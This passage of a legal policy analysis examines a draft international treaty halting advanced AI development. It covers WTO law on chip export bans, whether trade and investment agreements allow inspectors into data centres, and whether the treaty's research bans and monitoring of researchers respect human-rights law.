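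So the clause would allow a chip ban once a confrontation had begun, but the ban is meant to stop dangerous AI projects before then. The clause would also justify a ban more easily against a hostile government than a friendly one. Kim reads the panel rulings as requiring war or a complete severance of relations, a slightly stricter test than the "near-breakdown" in the Hong Kong case. Brazil would be far from meeting either test.

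### The American view and the Yaoundé conference

The United States has never accepted that WTO panels may review security measures. In March 2026 it proposed an official interpretation of the security exceptions in GATT and two other WTO agreements. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) quotes the text. Under the proposal, each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. If a member invoked the exception, a panel "would not review that invocation" and would only record it.

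If WTO members adopted this, parties to an AI treaty could defend the chip ban simply by calling it a security measure. But non-parties could use the same defence. If Brazil stayed outside the treaty, for example, it could stop selling critical minerals to every party on security grounds, and the parties would have no legal way to challenge it.

The Biden administration made a similar proposal in December 2024 but emphasised that an affected country could bring a non-violation complaint, which seeks compensation for trade benefits lost because of a measure, even a lawful one. This would be a sensible compromise for an AI treaty. The parties could keep the chip ban, and Brazil might get lower tariffs on its beef. According to the blog, the Trump administration has not made clear whether it still supports this remedy.

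The March proposal came just before the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, reports that the United States had added "essential security" to its list of reforms shortly beforehand. The conference did not change the security exceptions. It ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its core priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* explains that ministers settled on a direction for reform talks but couldn't formally adopt it because they disagreed about customs duties on digital trade. They sent the matter back to the General Council in Geneva, whose two-day meeting in October also produced no decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

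WTO members can adopt an official interpretation only with the support of three-quarters of the membership, and in practice they decide by consensus. The American reading therefore remains the position of one government, though an influential one, and the panels' reading is the best available guide to the law.

### American chip controls and China's complaint

The United States already restricts the sale of AI chips without any treaty. In October 2022 it introduced strict licensing for exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The rules also cover many chips made in other countries, because nearly all advanced chips depend on American software or equipment.

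In January 2025 the Biden administration issued worldwide chip export rules that divided countries into three groups. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), most countries could have imported the equivalent of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years, and could have doubled that by agreeing to align their export controls with American standards. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon the rules, which were never enforced. In January 2026 the administration loosened its restrictions on China by reviewing sales of some powerful chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal.

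The administration tightened the rules again in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such countries, including China, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for sales to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because buyers there might pass the chips on.

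Brazil could therefore complain today, and in one respect its case would be stronger than one against the treaty. American companies operating in Brazil don't need these licences if they meet certain reporting requirements, but Brazilian companies do. The United States could say that its own companies are easier to supervise, but a panel might still ask why a Brazilian company that accepted the same supervision should be treated differently.

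In December 2022 China asked the United States for consultations over its export controls, the first stage of a WTO dispute, and it has expanded its complaint three times since. It relies on Articles I and XI of GATT and on WTO rules about services, investment and patents. China says that the American control list covers about 2,800 items, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements, and that the real aim is to preserve America's technological lead. The United States replied that national security is a political matter that WTO dispute settlement can't resolve.

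China has not gone on to request a panel. It has extensive export controls of its own, including on rare earths, so it might not welcome a ruling that limits the security exception.

An AI treaty would answer some of China's objections. China could not easily accuse the parties of protecting a technological lead if they had capped their own training runs and opened their own data centres to inspectors. But if the parties kept building larger models while denying chips to others, China's argument would be even stronger against the treaty than it is against the American rules.

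### Trade bans in other treaties

Earlier treaties have restricted trade with countries outside them, mostly to protect the environment. The closest precedent is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its parties stopped importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also promised to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals, much as the AI draft restricts chip-making machines.

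| Agreement | Trade with outsiders | How an outsider can still trade |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Banned for the controlled chemicals | Show the parties that it complies with the same limits |
| CITES (endangered species) | Allowed with documents | Issue documents comparable to those the treaty requires |
| Basel Convention (hazardous waste) | Banned | Make a separate agreement with equally sound safeguards |
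| Kimberley scheme (rough diamonds) | Banned | Join the scheme |
| Draft AI treaty | Banned for AI chips and chip-making machines | Join the treaty |

No country has brought a WTO case against the trade rules of the three environmental treaties. This suggests that governments tolerate such rules when they serve a purpose nearly everyone supports. It doesn't prove that the rules comply with GATT, since almost every state has joined these treaties and few are left outside to bring a case. An AI treaty would be more exposed to a challenge in its early years, when many countries might still be outside it.

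All three environmental treaties let a non-party trade if it meets similar standards without joining. This is also what the shrimp rulings require, and the AI draft lacks it. A clause like this would fill the gap:

> The Parties shall permit sales of AI chips to a State outside this Treaty that observes the training limits and admits inspectors on the same terms as a Party. The agency shall decide each request within six months and give written reasons. The Parties shall offer every such State negotiations on joining.

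The clause covers chips but not the machines that make them. According to the drafters' notes, AI chips last only a few years, whereas a country that bought the machines could build a chip industry and then abandon its promises. The draft therefore treats machine sales more cautiously than chip sales even between parties, which would make a stricter rule for Brazil look less discriminatory.

### The Kimberley waiver

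The Kimberley scheme began in 2003, after rebel groups in countries such as Sierra Leone and Angola had paid for wars by selling diamonds. Participating governments certify that rough diamonds have not financed rebels, and trade these diamonds only with one another. A group of WTO members feared that this restriction broke GATT, so they asked for a waiver, a decision by WTO members to suspend particular rules.

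The WTO granted a waiver for the diamond scheme in May 2003 and has extended it repeatedly. It suspends Articles I, XI and XIII for the scheme, the same three articles that Brazil would invoke over chips. The decision also says that it doesn't prejudge whether the scheme would have been lawful without a waiver. Parties to an AI treaty should ask for the same wording, because otherwise their request could look like an admission that the chip ban is illegal.

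A waiver requires exceptional circumstances and, if it lasts more than a year, an annual review. If WTO members can't reach consensus, three-quarters of them must vote for it, and they hardly ever vote. Many governments would want to defend their access to AI chips, whereas few wanted to be seen defending blood diamonds. If Brazil objected, it could block consensus and force a vote that the treaty's parties might lose.

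### Winning a case without an appeal body

Even if Brazil won before a panel, the United States could prevent the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it. The appeal would then stay pending indefinitely, as happened when the United States appealed the 2022 steel and Hong Kong rulings. On 24 November 2026, the United States rejected a proposal from 132 members to start filling the vacancies, the 102nd time the group had presented it, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

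Brazil would have better prospects against the EU. Both belong, as does Japan, to an interim arrangement under which members send appeals to arbitration, so Brazil could get a final ruling on the ASML machine. The legal risk of a chip ban would therefore be greatest for the parties that have done most to keep the WTO's dispute system working.

That risk is also limited. The WTO can't order the EU to pay for past losses. If the EU kept the ban after losing the case, the WTO could authorise Brazil to retaliate, for example with tariffs on European goods, up to roughly the value of the trade it was losing. For many non-parties that amount would be small, and the EU might decide to accept the retaliation and keep the ban.

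### The legal routes, from strongest to weakest

1. **A Security Council decision.** It would bind Brazil as well as the treaty's parties, and paragraph (c) of the security exception expressly protects states that carry it out. Any permanent member could veto it.
2. **A WTO waiver.** It would remove the breach completely for as long as it lasted, but members that want chips could refuse to grant or renew it.
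3. **The exception for human life.** No panel has applied it to AI, and the ban would have to be necessary and fair. But the parties need no one's permission to use it.
4. **The military-supply clause.** It would be reliable for sales to armed forces and their contractors, and doubtful for everyone else.
5. **The emergency clause.** It would probably fail in peacetime, though it could become the best defence in a serious confrontation.
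6. **The claim that no panel may review security measures.** Every panel to consider it has rejected it. The United States can still rely on it in practice, as long as there is no Appellate Body.

A chip ban might also be a lawful countermeasure if Brazil had first broken a duty of its own, but a WTO panel probably would not accept that defence. The parties would do best to write the treaty for the third route and also ask for a waiver. If they can show that Brazil could have had the chips by accepting the same inspections as Japan, they will have a good answer to most of Brazil's complaint.

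## Do trade-secret, source-code and investment rules stand in the way of inspections?

A government that joined an AI treaty would have to let inspectors into data centres on its territory. Some of those data centres belong to foreign companies whose home countries may not have joined. The companies or their governments could object under digital trade agreements that protect source code, the WTO's rules on trade secrets, or investment treaties. None of these rules forbids inspections in general, but poor drafting could make some inspections unlawful and closing some data centres very expensive.

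Suppose Canada joins an AI treaty, but the United States and Japan do not. An American company and a Japanese company each train models at their own large data centre in Quebec. Inspectors want to count the chips, check the records of training runs and, if something looks wrong, examine the code and the model. The hard cases involve owners from countries outside the treaty, because if all three countries had joined, the AI treaty would usually prevail over their earlier agreements.

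### What the source-code clauses forbid

Source code is the human-readable text of a program. Article 19.16 of the *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, which Americans call the USMCA, forbids Canada to require "the transfer of, or access to, a source code of software" that an American owns. The ban also covers "an algorithm expressed in that source code", and it applies when a government demands access "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) explains that the stated purpose of such clauses is to stop governments from making foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access.

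Article 14.17 of the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, contains a similar ban. It covers only "mass-market software" and excludes "software used for critical infrastructure". Canada and Japan are both members, so the ban could protect the Japanese company's software.

Most of the inspectors' work wouldn't involve source code, since they can count chips and measure electricity use without it. The clauses also protect only foreign-owned software. The United States could order OpenAI to show its code to international inspectors without breaking its promises to Canada or Mexico. American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, so many of the most important inspections would take place in the developer's home country, where the clauses don't apply.

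It is less clear whether the clauses cover a trained model. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. No programmer writes them, so the natural reading is that they are not source code. But neither agreement defines "source code". *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that computer scientists have no settled definition either, and that the term could reasonably include algorithms and training data. The USMCA also defines "algorithm" broadly, as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem, which gives a company more room to argue that its model is covered.

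The ban would probably apply if Canada stopped the American company from running its training software until inspectors had read the code. A fine for refusing access is arguably not a condition for using the software, though judges might see little difference.

### Would the exceptions cover a treaty audit?

The USMCA lets a regulator demand code "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The scope of this power depends largely on the word "specific". Rosborough (2025), in *Source Code*, a report on the right to repair, thinks the word requires an ad hoc inquiry outside any general regulatory scheme. Public Citizen (2025), an American consumer group, complains that regulators may need to see the code before they can show grounds for an investigation.

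Rosborough's reading of the exception, which would exclude routine audits under an AI treaty, seems too narrow. The exception lists inspections and examinations, which regulators often carry out without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. An audit of one named data centre or one training run looks specific enough to qualify, but a rule that every developer must file all its code with an agency does not.

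The exception also covers only a regulator or court "of a Party", so it does not cover an international agency. Canada should therefore have its own regulator demand the code, and let the treaty's inspectors examine it under the regulator's supervision.

The CPTPP has no exception for regulators who want to see source code. It lets a government require a company to modify its code to comply with the law, but Jones and colleagues point out that this doesn't include a right to access the code. The Software Freedom Law Center was less concerned in *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2015). It argued that the exclusions remove most of the ban's effect and that they cover disclosure for regulatory compliance. The treaty text doesn't support the claim about disclosure, because it mentions only modification.

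The limit to mass-market software is more useful to inspectors. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is probably mass-market software, but the code used to train it and an unreleased research model probably aren't, because the company doesn't sell them to the public. Inspectors most need to see these two things.

If all this failed, Canada could rely on the security exceptions in the two agreements. They are wider than GATT's because a party may take any measure it considers necessary for its essential security interests, without having to point to a war or emergency. Canada would therefore have a good chance of winning a dispute over an audit aimed at catastrophic risk. Jones and colleagues note that these clauses generally give rights only to governments, so the companies could not normally bring such a dispute themselves.

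Source-code clauses in trade agreements can weaken regulation even if no one brings a dispute. According to Jones and colleagues, the EU scaled back its ambitions for the AI Act during drafting to keep it consistent with the clauses in its own trade agreements.

### Newer agreements

| Agreement | When may a government demand foreign source code? |
|---|---|
| CPTPP (2018) | No exception for regulators, but the ban covers only mass-market software |
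| USMCA (2018) | For a specific investigation, inspection or similar proceeding |
| UK–Ukraine (2023) | For an investigation, inspection or similar proceeding, without the word "specific" |
| EU–Singapore (2025) | Before or after a product reaches the market, to enforce laws with a legitimate public purpose |
| India–EU (2026) | For investigations, inspections and similar proceedings, and to solve competition problems |
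| WTO electronic commerce text (2026) | No source-code clause |

The EU–Singapore agreement is the best model for an AI treaty because it expressly allows checks before release. But the wording Rosborough quotes refers to authorities of a party, so an international agency would again have to work through the host country's regulator.

Kushe (2026) argues in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* that the India–EU agreement lets Indian regulators see code only after a case has begun. She prefers India's agreement with Britain, which mentions "algorithmic accountability" and does not protect descriptions of an algorithm in other documents. Her criticism may be too strong, since the India–EU exceptions also cover inspections, but India would have been wise to ask for the clearer wording.

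The agreement attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) has no source-code clause, although Article 35 allows later talks on outstanding issues. Irion records that the United States, the EU and Japan had supported such a clause in the negotiations and that China opposed it. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support, citing the need for room to regulate AI. The agreement covers 67 WTO members, according to Ziegler's *WTO* (2026), and Kanth's *MC14* (2026) reports that the United States has stayed out. The agreement needs 45 acceptances to enter into force, so for now it does not affect inspections.

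### May a government demand trade secrets?

Where no source-code clause applies, a company can still object that its code and weights are trade secrets. Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, protects information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a well-guarded model clearly meet these conditions.

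But Article 39 doesn't forbid governments to demand information for safety reasons. It obliges them to let owners of secrets stop others from acquiring, disclosing or using those secrets "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices", for example by breaching a confidence. Its third paragraph deals with the secret test data that makers of drugs and farm chemicals must submit to governments before they can sell a new product. Governments must protect this data against unfair commercial use, and may disclose it only if this is necessary to protect the public or if they have taken steps to prevent such use. The paragraph doesn't cover AI, but it shows that the negotiators thought mandatory disclosure to regulators was normal.

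An inspection is compatible with TRIPS if the inspectors keep what they learn confidential. If an inspector passes a company's model weights to a competitor, Article 39 requires Canada to give the company a legal remedy, but international organisations and their staff usually have immunity from lawsuits. Canada could then face a complaint that it had let in inspectors whom the company could not sue.

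### How chemical weapons inspectors keep secrets

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on protecting confidential information. The convention's agency, the OPCW, has carried out thousands of inspections at private chemical plants. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record information they come across that is unrelated to compliance, and staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. A state can also reject particular inspectors in advance. A similar rule in an AI treaty would let the United States and China refuse each other's inspectors.

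If secrets leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate, and may waive the immunity of a staff member who committed a serious breach. But the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so a chemical company might only have a claim against one former inspector. Such a claim would not compensate an AI company that had lost a model worth billions of dollars.

When an accusation leads to a short-notice inspection, the convention lets the host country protect unrelated secrets through "managed access". The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but must then make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in other ways. This is harder with AI, because inspectors need to examine the computers themselves. The secrets are also easier to steal than a chemical plant's, because a large model's weights fit on a few portable drives.

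AI inspectors should therefore run their tests on machines inside the data centre and take away only the results. The United States insisted on a similar limit in 1997, when the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on condition that no chemical samples left American territory for analysis. Testing on site makes inspectors depend more on the people they are inspecting. They would need a reliable way to confirm that they are testing the model the company trained, since the company could otherwise show them a harmless substitute.

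### What can the owner of a closed data centre claim?

Investment treaties are a bigger financial risk, because many of them let a foreign company sue the host state directly before arbitrators. The Japanese owner could sue Canada this way under the CPTPP. The American owner could not do so under the USMCA, because Canada did not accept investor arbitration in that agreement, but it might be able to sue through a subsidiary that does substantial business in another CPTPP country.

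If Canada closed the data centre, the owner's main claim would be indirect expropriation, meaning the government had left it with legal title but destroyed the investment's value. The owner could also claim a breach of fair and equitable treatment, which protects investors against arbitrary decisions, unfair procedures and sometimes broken promises.

The leading case supporting public regulation is *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016). Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80% of each cigarette packet and allowed only one variety per brand, so the company had to withdraw seven of its thirteen products. It sued under a treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay and asked for about $22 million. The arbitrators rejected all its claims and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. They held that honest, non-discriminatory regulation to protect public health is not expropriation.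 They also thought that a tobacco company could only expect stricter regulation over time, because the harm of smoking was so widely recognised. One of the three arbitrators dissented on the one-variety rule, which he considered arbitrary.

The arbitrators relied partly on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which gave Uruguay, a small country, evidence that it could not easily have collected itself. An AI treaty could help Canada in the same way. If dozens of governments had agreed that large training runs were dangerous, Canada wouldn't have to prove the danger from scratch.

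But the Philip Morris case was easier for the government than a closed data centre would be. The company kept a profitable business in Uruguay, and nobody seriously doubts that smoking kills. In *Tecmed v. Mexico* (2003), Mexico refused to renew the permit of a Spanish-owned hazardous waste landfill. The arbitrators found that local political opposition explained the refusal better than any serious danger, and awarded about $5.5 million. A government may also have to pay for a closure ordered for safety reasons. After the Fukushima accident, Germany decided to shut its nuclear power stations early, and the Swedish company Vattenfall brought an arbitration. Germany's constitutional court also found that the power companies deserved some compensation. In 2021, before the arbitrators had ruled, Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.4 billion, including €1.4 billion to Vattenfall.

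The CPTPP's wording favours Canada. Under its expropriation annex, non-discriminatory measures to protect health, safety or the environment are not indirect expropriation "except in rare circumstances". Canada's defence would be very strong if the owner had hidden a banned training run. The defence would also be good if the treaty required every country to close such facilities and the owner could still sell the chips or use them for permitted work. It would be weak if Canada closed the Japanese data centre and left a similar Canadian one open.

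Governments compete for data centres with tax breaks and electricity deals. If a government guarantees an investor unchanged rules for twenty years and an AI treaty then forces it to change them, it may have to pay compensation. Governments should therefore stop giving such guarantees now.

### Drafting fixes

Between parties to the AI treaty, a general conflict clause would already give inspections priority over source-code rules. The treaty should also state that source-code clauses do not cover weights, training data or records of training runs. For companies from non-parties, each national regulator should make the inspection request itself and name the facility or training run. Canada could also ask for a clarification of the USMCA, which its members are reviewing. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as one possible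 change. The clarification would only need to confirm that a scheduled safety audit counts as a "specific" inspection and that a regulator may bring international experts.

The treaty should copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's confidentiality rules but add proper compensation. If an inspector leaks a model, the inspection agency should compensate the company that owns it, using insurance or a fund that the treaty's parties finance. A company of any nationality should be able to take its claim to independent arbitrators, because the agency will be immune in ordinary courts.

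Article 29.5 of the CPTPP lets a government deny foreign companies arbitration over its tobacco-control measures. Parties to an AI treaty could agree to follow this precedent for closures and limits that the treaty requires. If Japan, for example, stayed out of the AI treaty, its companies would keep their right to arbitration unless Japan agreed to change the CPTPP. Governments could also leave an investment treaty, but many older ones keep protecting existing investments for ten years or more after they end.

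Canada can still reduce the risk from non-party owners by treating them fairly. Except in an emergency, it should give them notice, a hearing and written reasons, apply the same rules to Canadian companies, and allow time to sell the chips or move them to a monitored facility. The treaty should require every party to take these steps, because one careless closure could lead to an award large enough to deter other governments from enforcing the rules.

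## Would an AI treaty's own restrictions respect human rights?

A government that bans a line of AI research under a treaty, or monitors the people who might pursue it, limits those people's human rights and has to justify doing so. It could probably meet the legal test for a ban on a short list of dangerous techniques, but probably not for a ban on improving AI in general.

A government can't answer a human-rights complaint just by pointing out that a treaty required the restriction. International drug treaties, for example, restrict research on substances such as cannabis. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020), on science, treats these restrictions as limits on a human right that still need justification.

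### Two versions of Article VIII

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published two versions of its draft treaty, one of which restricts more research than the other. Article VIII of the narrower version, by Scher and colleagues, restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. That includes methods that greatly improve general-purpose models or cut the computation they need, training methods that work outside monitored data centres, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, remains unrestricted.

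Article VIII of *If Anyone Builds It* is much broader. It covers any improvement to the methods for building frontier models that makes AI more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

In both versions, the treaty's agency sorts restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prevent. Parties may not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work, or help anyone else with it. The agency can change the categories later.

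Other articles extend monitoring from data centres to people. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

### The rights and the test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects freedom of expression, which includes publishing research. Article 17 forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (ICESCR) protects everyone's right to benefit from science and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. The United States has ratified only the ICCPR and China only the ICESCR, but most other countries are bound by all three articles.

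Governments may limit these rights if the restriction passes a four-part test. It must have a basis in clear law (legality) and serve a permitted aim. It must also be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work, and its harm must not outweigh its benefit (proportionality). Article 19 of the ICCPR lists the permitted aims, which include national security, public health and the rights of others. The ICESCR permits only one aim, promoting "the general welfare in a democratic society".

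According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), the freedom to hold opinions has no exceptions, so governments may never punish people for their opinions, including scientific ones. A treaty could stop a scientist from publishing a training method, but governments could not punish the scientist for believing that superintelligence would be safe.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights accepts that limits on how scientists work can be necessary, but places a "strict burden of justification" on limits to the content of research. Article VIII is therefore harder to defend than a cap on training computation, because it restricts what scientists may find out, while the cap mostly limits how they work.

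### The narrow ban

**Legality** is the narrow ban's weakest point. The ban depends on words like "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", and the draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody has built such a system, so a researcher with a slightly better training method can't know whether it is a material step towards one. The penalties could include prison. The agency would answer researchers' questions about what the ban covers, which helps, but a published list of prohibited techniques would help much more.

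**The aim** is easy to defend. The Preamble of *If Anyone Builds It* describes the danger as "the deaths of all people", and preventing that would serve national security, public health and the general welfare.

The **necessity** of research limits depends on how fast algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the draft leaves runs below 10²² unmonitored. Without research limits, a cap on training computation would therefore soon stop working.

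The treaty could lower the cap every year instead of restricting research, but the agency would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which would invade privacy far more than restricting a few thousand specialists. This is a good argument for limiting research on training methods. It is less convincing for chip design, since the agency would already track every new AI chip from the factory. The drafters reply that efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide.

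**Proportionality** is a closer question. Most science could continue, and the people affected could work on applications. But the UN Human Rights Committee asks governments to show a direct and immediate connection between what someone says and the threat. A paper on cheaper training would threaten lives only indirectly, because somebody would have to use the method and evade the cap. A court would find it easier to uphold a ban on publishing a working recipe than one on publishing a general idea.

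With a precise list of techniques, the narrow ban would probably pass, as long as the judges accepted that the danger was real.

### The broad ban

The broad ban is clearer in one respect, because whether a method makes AI more efficient is easier to judge than whether it leads to superintelligence. But it covers far too much. *If Anyone Builds It* defines AI as any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, so research into AI "beyond machine learning" could include a student's chess program. The agency might choose only to monitor such work, but the student's freedom would then depend on an official's discretion, which the legality requirement is meant to prevent.

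The broad ban has the same aim as the narrow one, so it passes that step. It fails on necessity, and the best evidence is the narrow version, which the same institute wrote. Scher and colleagues have reason to worry about other kinds of AI, because one of them might need so little computation that the cap would miss it. That justifies watching those fields and restricting a method that starts to look dangerous, as the narrow version allows, but not restricting all of them in advance.

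The ban is also disproportionate because it could stop research that makes AI safer. Training models on human feedback, for example, came partly out of safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. The treaty is meant to allow time for safety research, so prohibiting some of the best of that research would be at odds with its purpose.

### Watching chips and people

Measuring a data centre's electricity use barely affects anyone's privacy, but rerunning its computations to check what the chips did could expose users' conversations, and training data can contain medical records. The draft limits inspectors' access to training data and requires that access to be logged. A court would expect similar protection for everything else inspectors see.

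Monitoring people is harder to justify. The draft covers former researchers in restricted fields and people now working in "adjacent areas". Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. Tracking where several hundred specialists work might be proportionate, but doing the same for all 70,000 conference attendees would not be.

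The draft's worst privacy problem is in Article X, which requires the agency to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. If a researcher who fled China described her work and contacts to the agency in Europe, the agency would have to send her interview to Beijing. The same article promises to protect whistleblowers' identities, but the draft doesn't explain how the agency could do both.

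### How governments already restrict dangerous research

Since 1946, American law has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. In 1979 the government used this "born secret" rule to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case after others published similar information.

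Export controls restrict technical information as well as goods. Under the American "deemed export" rule, a company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in its own office. Until 1996 the United States classified encryption software as a military item. A mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish his encryption code, and an appeals panel ruled for him in 1999. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. American export controls now mostly exempt published information and basic research, both of which Article VIII would restrict.

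A case from biology is a closer comparison. In 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The Dutch government required him to get an export licence before he published the method. He got one and published in 2012, but still challenged the requirement in court. A lower court sided with the government, but in 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

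These cases show that governments can restrict research, but they don't settle whether human-rights law allows it, because all three ended without a final answer. They suggest that narrow rules last longer. Restrictions in biology usually concern particular pathogens or experiments. In 1975, scientists at a meeting in Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, but did not try to stop genetic engineering.

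### Kadi, Al-Dulimi and a blacklist of AI researchers

Governments might enforce a treaty by freezing the assets of people and companies that break it. If the UN Security Council ordered the freeze, states would have to obey even if another treaty said otherwise. But European courts have insisted on reviewing how governments carry out such orders.

In October 2001 a UN sanctions committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi resident, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets. A lower EU court held in 2005 that it had almost no power to review the freeze, because the EU was carrying out a UN decision. The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed in 2008. According to the court's *The Court Annuls the Council Regulation* (2008), the judges were reviewing the EU's regulation and not the Security Council's resolution, so the resolution kept its priority in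 international law. They accepted that the EU could freeze the money without warning, since a warning would let Kadi move it. But the EU had to give him its reasons as soon as possible afterwards, and it had never shown him any evidence. The court annulled the freeze but left it in place for up to three months so the EU could fix these failures.

The EU listed Kadi again, and in 2013 the court ruled for him a second time. It held that at least one of the stated reasons for a listing must be specific and supported by enough evidence.

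*Al-Dulimi* (2016) concerned Switzerland, which isn't in the EU. The Security Council had ordered states to freeze the assets of senior figures in Saddam Hussein's government and transfer them to a fund for Iraq. Swiss judges checked only that Khalaf Al-Dulimi's name was on the UN list and that the assets belonged to him. According to the Swiss government's *Switzerland breached European Convention in Al-Dulimi case* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights found by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated his right to a hearing. The Court presumed that the Council doesn't mean to violate human rights unless it says so clearly. Since the resolution didn't rule out court review, the Court held that Swiss judges should have checked that the listing wasn't arbitrary.

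That is a weaker check than the full review in *Kadi*. It also let the court avoid deciding what happens when the Council explicitly forbids review.

The nearest precedent for an AI lab is Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. In 2012 the EU froze its assets for allegedly lending laboratories to companies in Iran's nuclear programme. The university won its case in 2014 because the EU had produced no evidence of this, according to Counsel's *Sharif University of Technology v European Council*. But four months later the EU put it back on the sanctions list. This time the EU cited the university's cooperation agreements with Iranian government bodies already under sanctions, according to the EU General Court's *Judgments nº T-52/15 of The General Court, April 28, 2016* (2016). The university was still on the list in July 2025.

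A blacklist of AI researchers would therefore be possible in Europe, but governments would have to be ready to defend each listing. Giving the reason as "worked on restricted research" would be too vague. A statement that a named lab ran a prohibited training experiment on a particular date might be enough, if the government could prove it. Much of the proof would come from intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to disclose their sources, so some justified listings would probably fail.

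### Can the threat of extinction justify almost anything?

Defenders of the treaty can reasonably reply to these objections that states also have a duty to protect life, and that people must be alive to exercise their freedom to publish. If a research ban lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives in expectation. Making a few thousand researchers change jobs seems a small burden by comparison.

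This argument can justify severe restrictions, but only if they reduce the risk, so it can't justify restricting a chess program. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights also notes that the precautionary principle is more controversial for research itself than for the use of its results. This is another reason a training cap is easier to defend than a research ban.

Scher and colleagues make a related argument in response to the charge that their treaty could help authoritarian governments. Without it, they say, control of superintelligence might rest with one to ten people. That is a good reason to prefer their treaty to none. But the necessity test compares a restriction with milder ones that would also work, so their argument doesn't justify sharing interviews unfiltered.

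Governments could also declare an emergency, since the ICCPR lets them suspend some rights, including expression and privacy, when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation. But such measures are meant to be temporary, and the drafters think their halt might last for decades. Even in an emergency, a government may not torture people or punish them for work that was legal when they did it.

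### Safeguards

These changes would give the research and monitoring rules a much better chance in court:

- **A public list of prohibited techniques.** The agency should update it regularly, and nobody should face punishment for work done before a technique was on it.
- **Quick rulings.** A researcher should be able to ask whether a project or paper is allowed, get an answer with reasons within 30 days, and appeal to an independent court that can examine secret evidence.
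- **Clear exemptions.** These should cover safety research, the teaching of material that is already public, and criticism of the treaty.
- **Limits on monitoring people.** The agency should track only those with the skills to build frontier models, and should need a judge's approval for anything more intrusive than an interview or employment records.
- **Filtered information.** The agency should remove names and personal details before it shares reports, unless a government needs them to investigate a particular violation.
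- **An expiry date.** The research ban should lapse after three years unless the parties renew it on fresh evidence.
- **Fair blacklists.** Anyone listed should get reasons, access to money for living expenses, and an independent review. The UN created an ombudsperson for its al-Qaeda list in 2009, after *Kadi*, and an AI list should have one from the start.
- **Other work for researchers.** From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A similar fund would make the ban less harsh, and would give AI researchers less reason to break it.

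## Would an AI treaty survive a war, and what would humanitarian law add?

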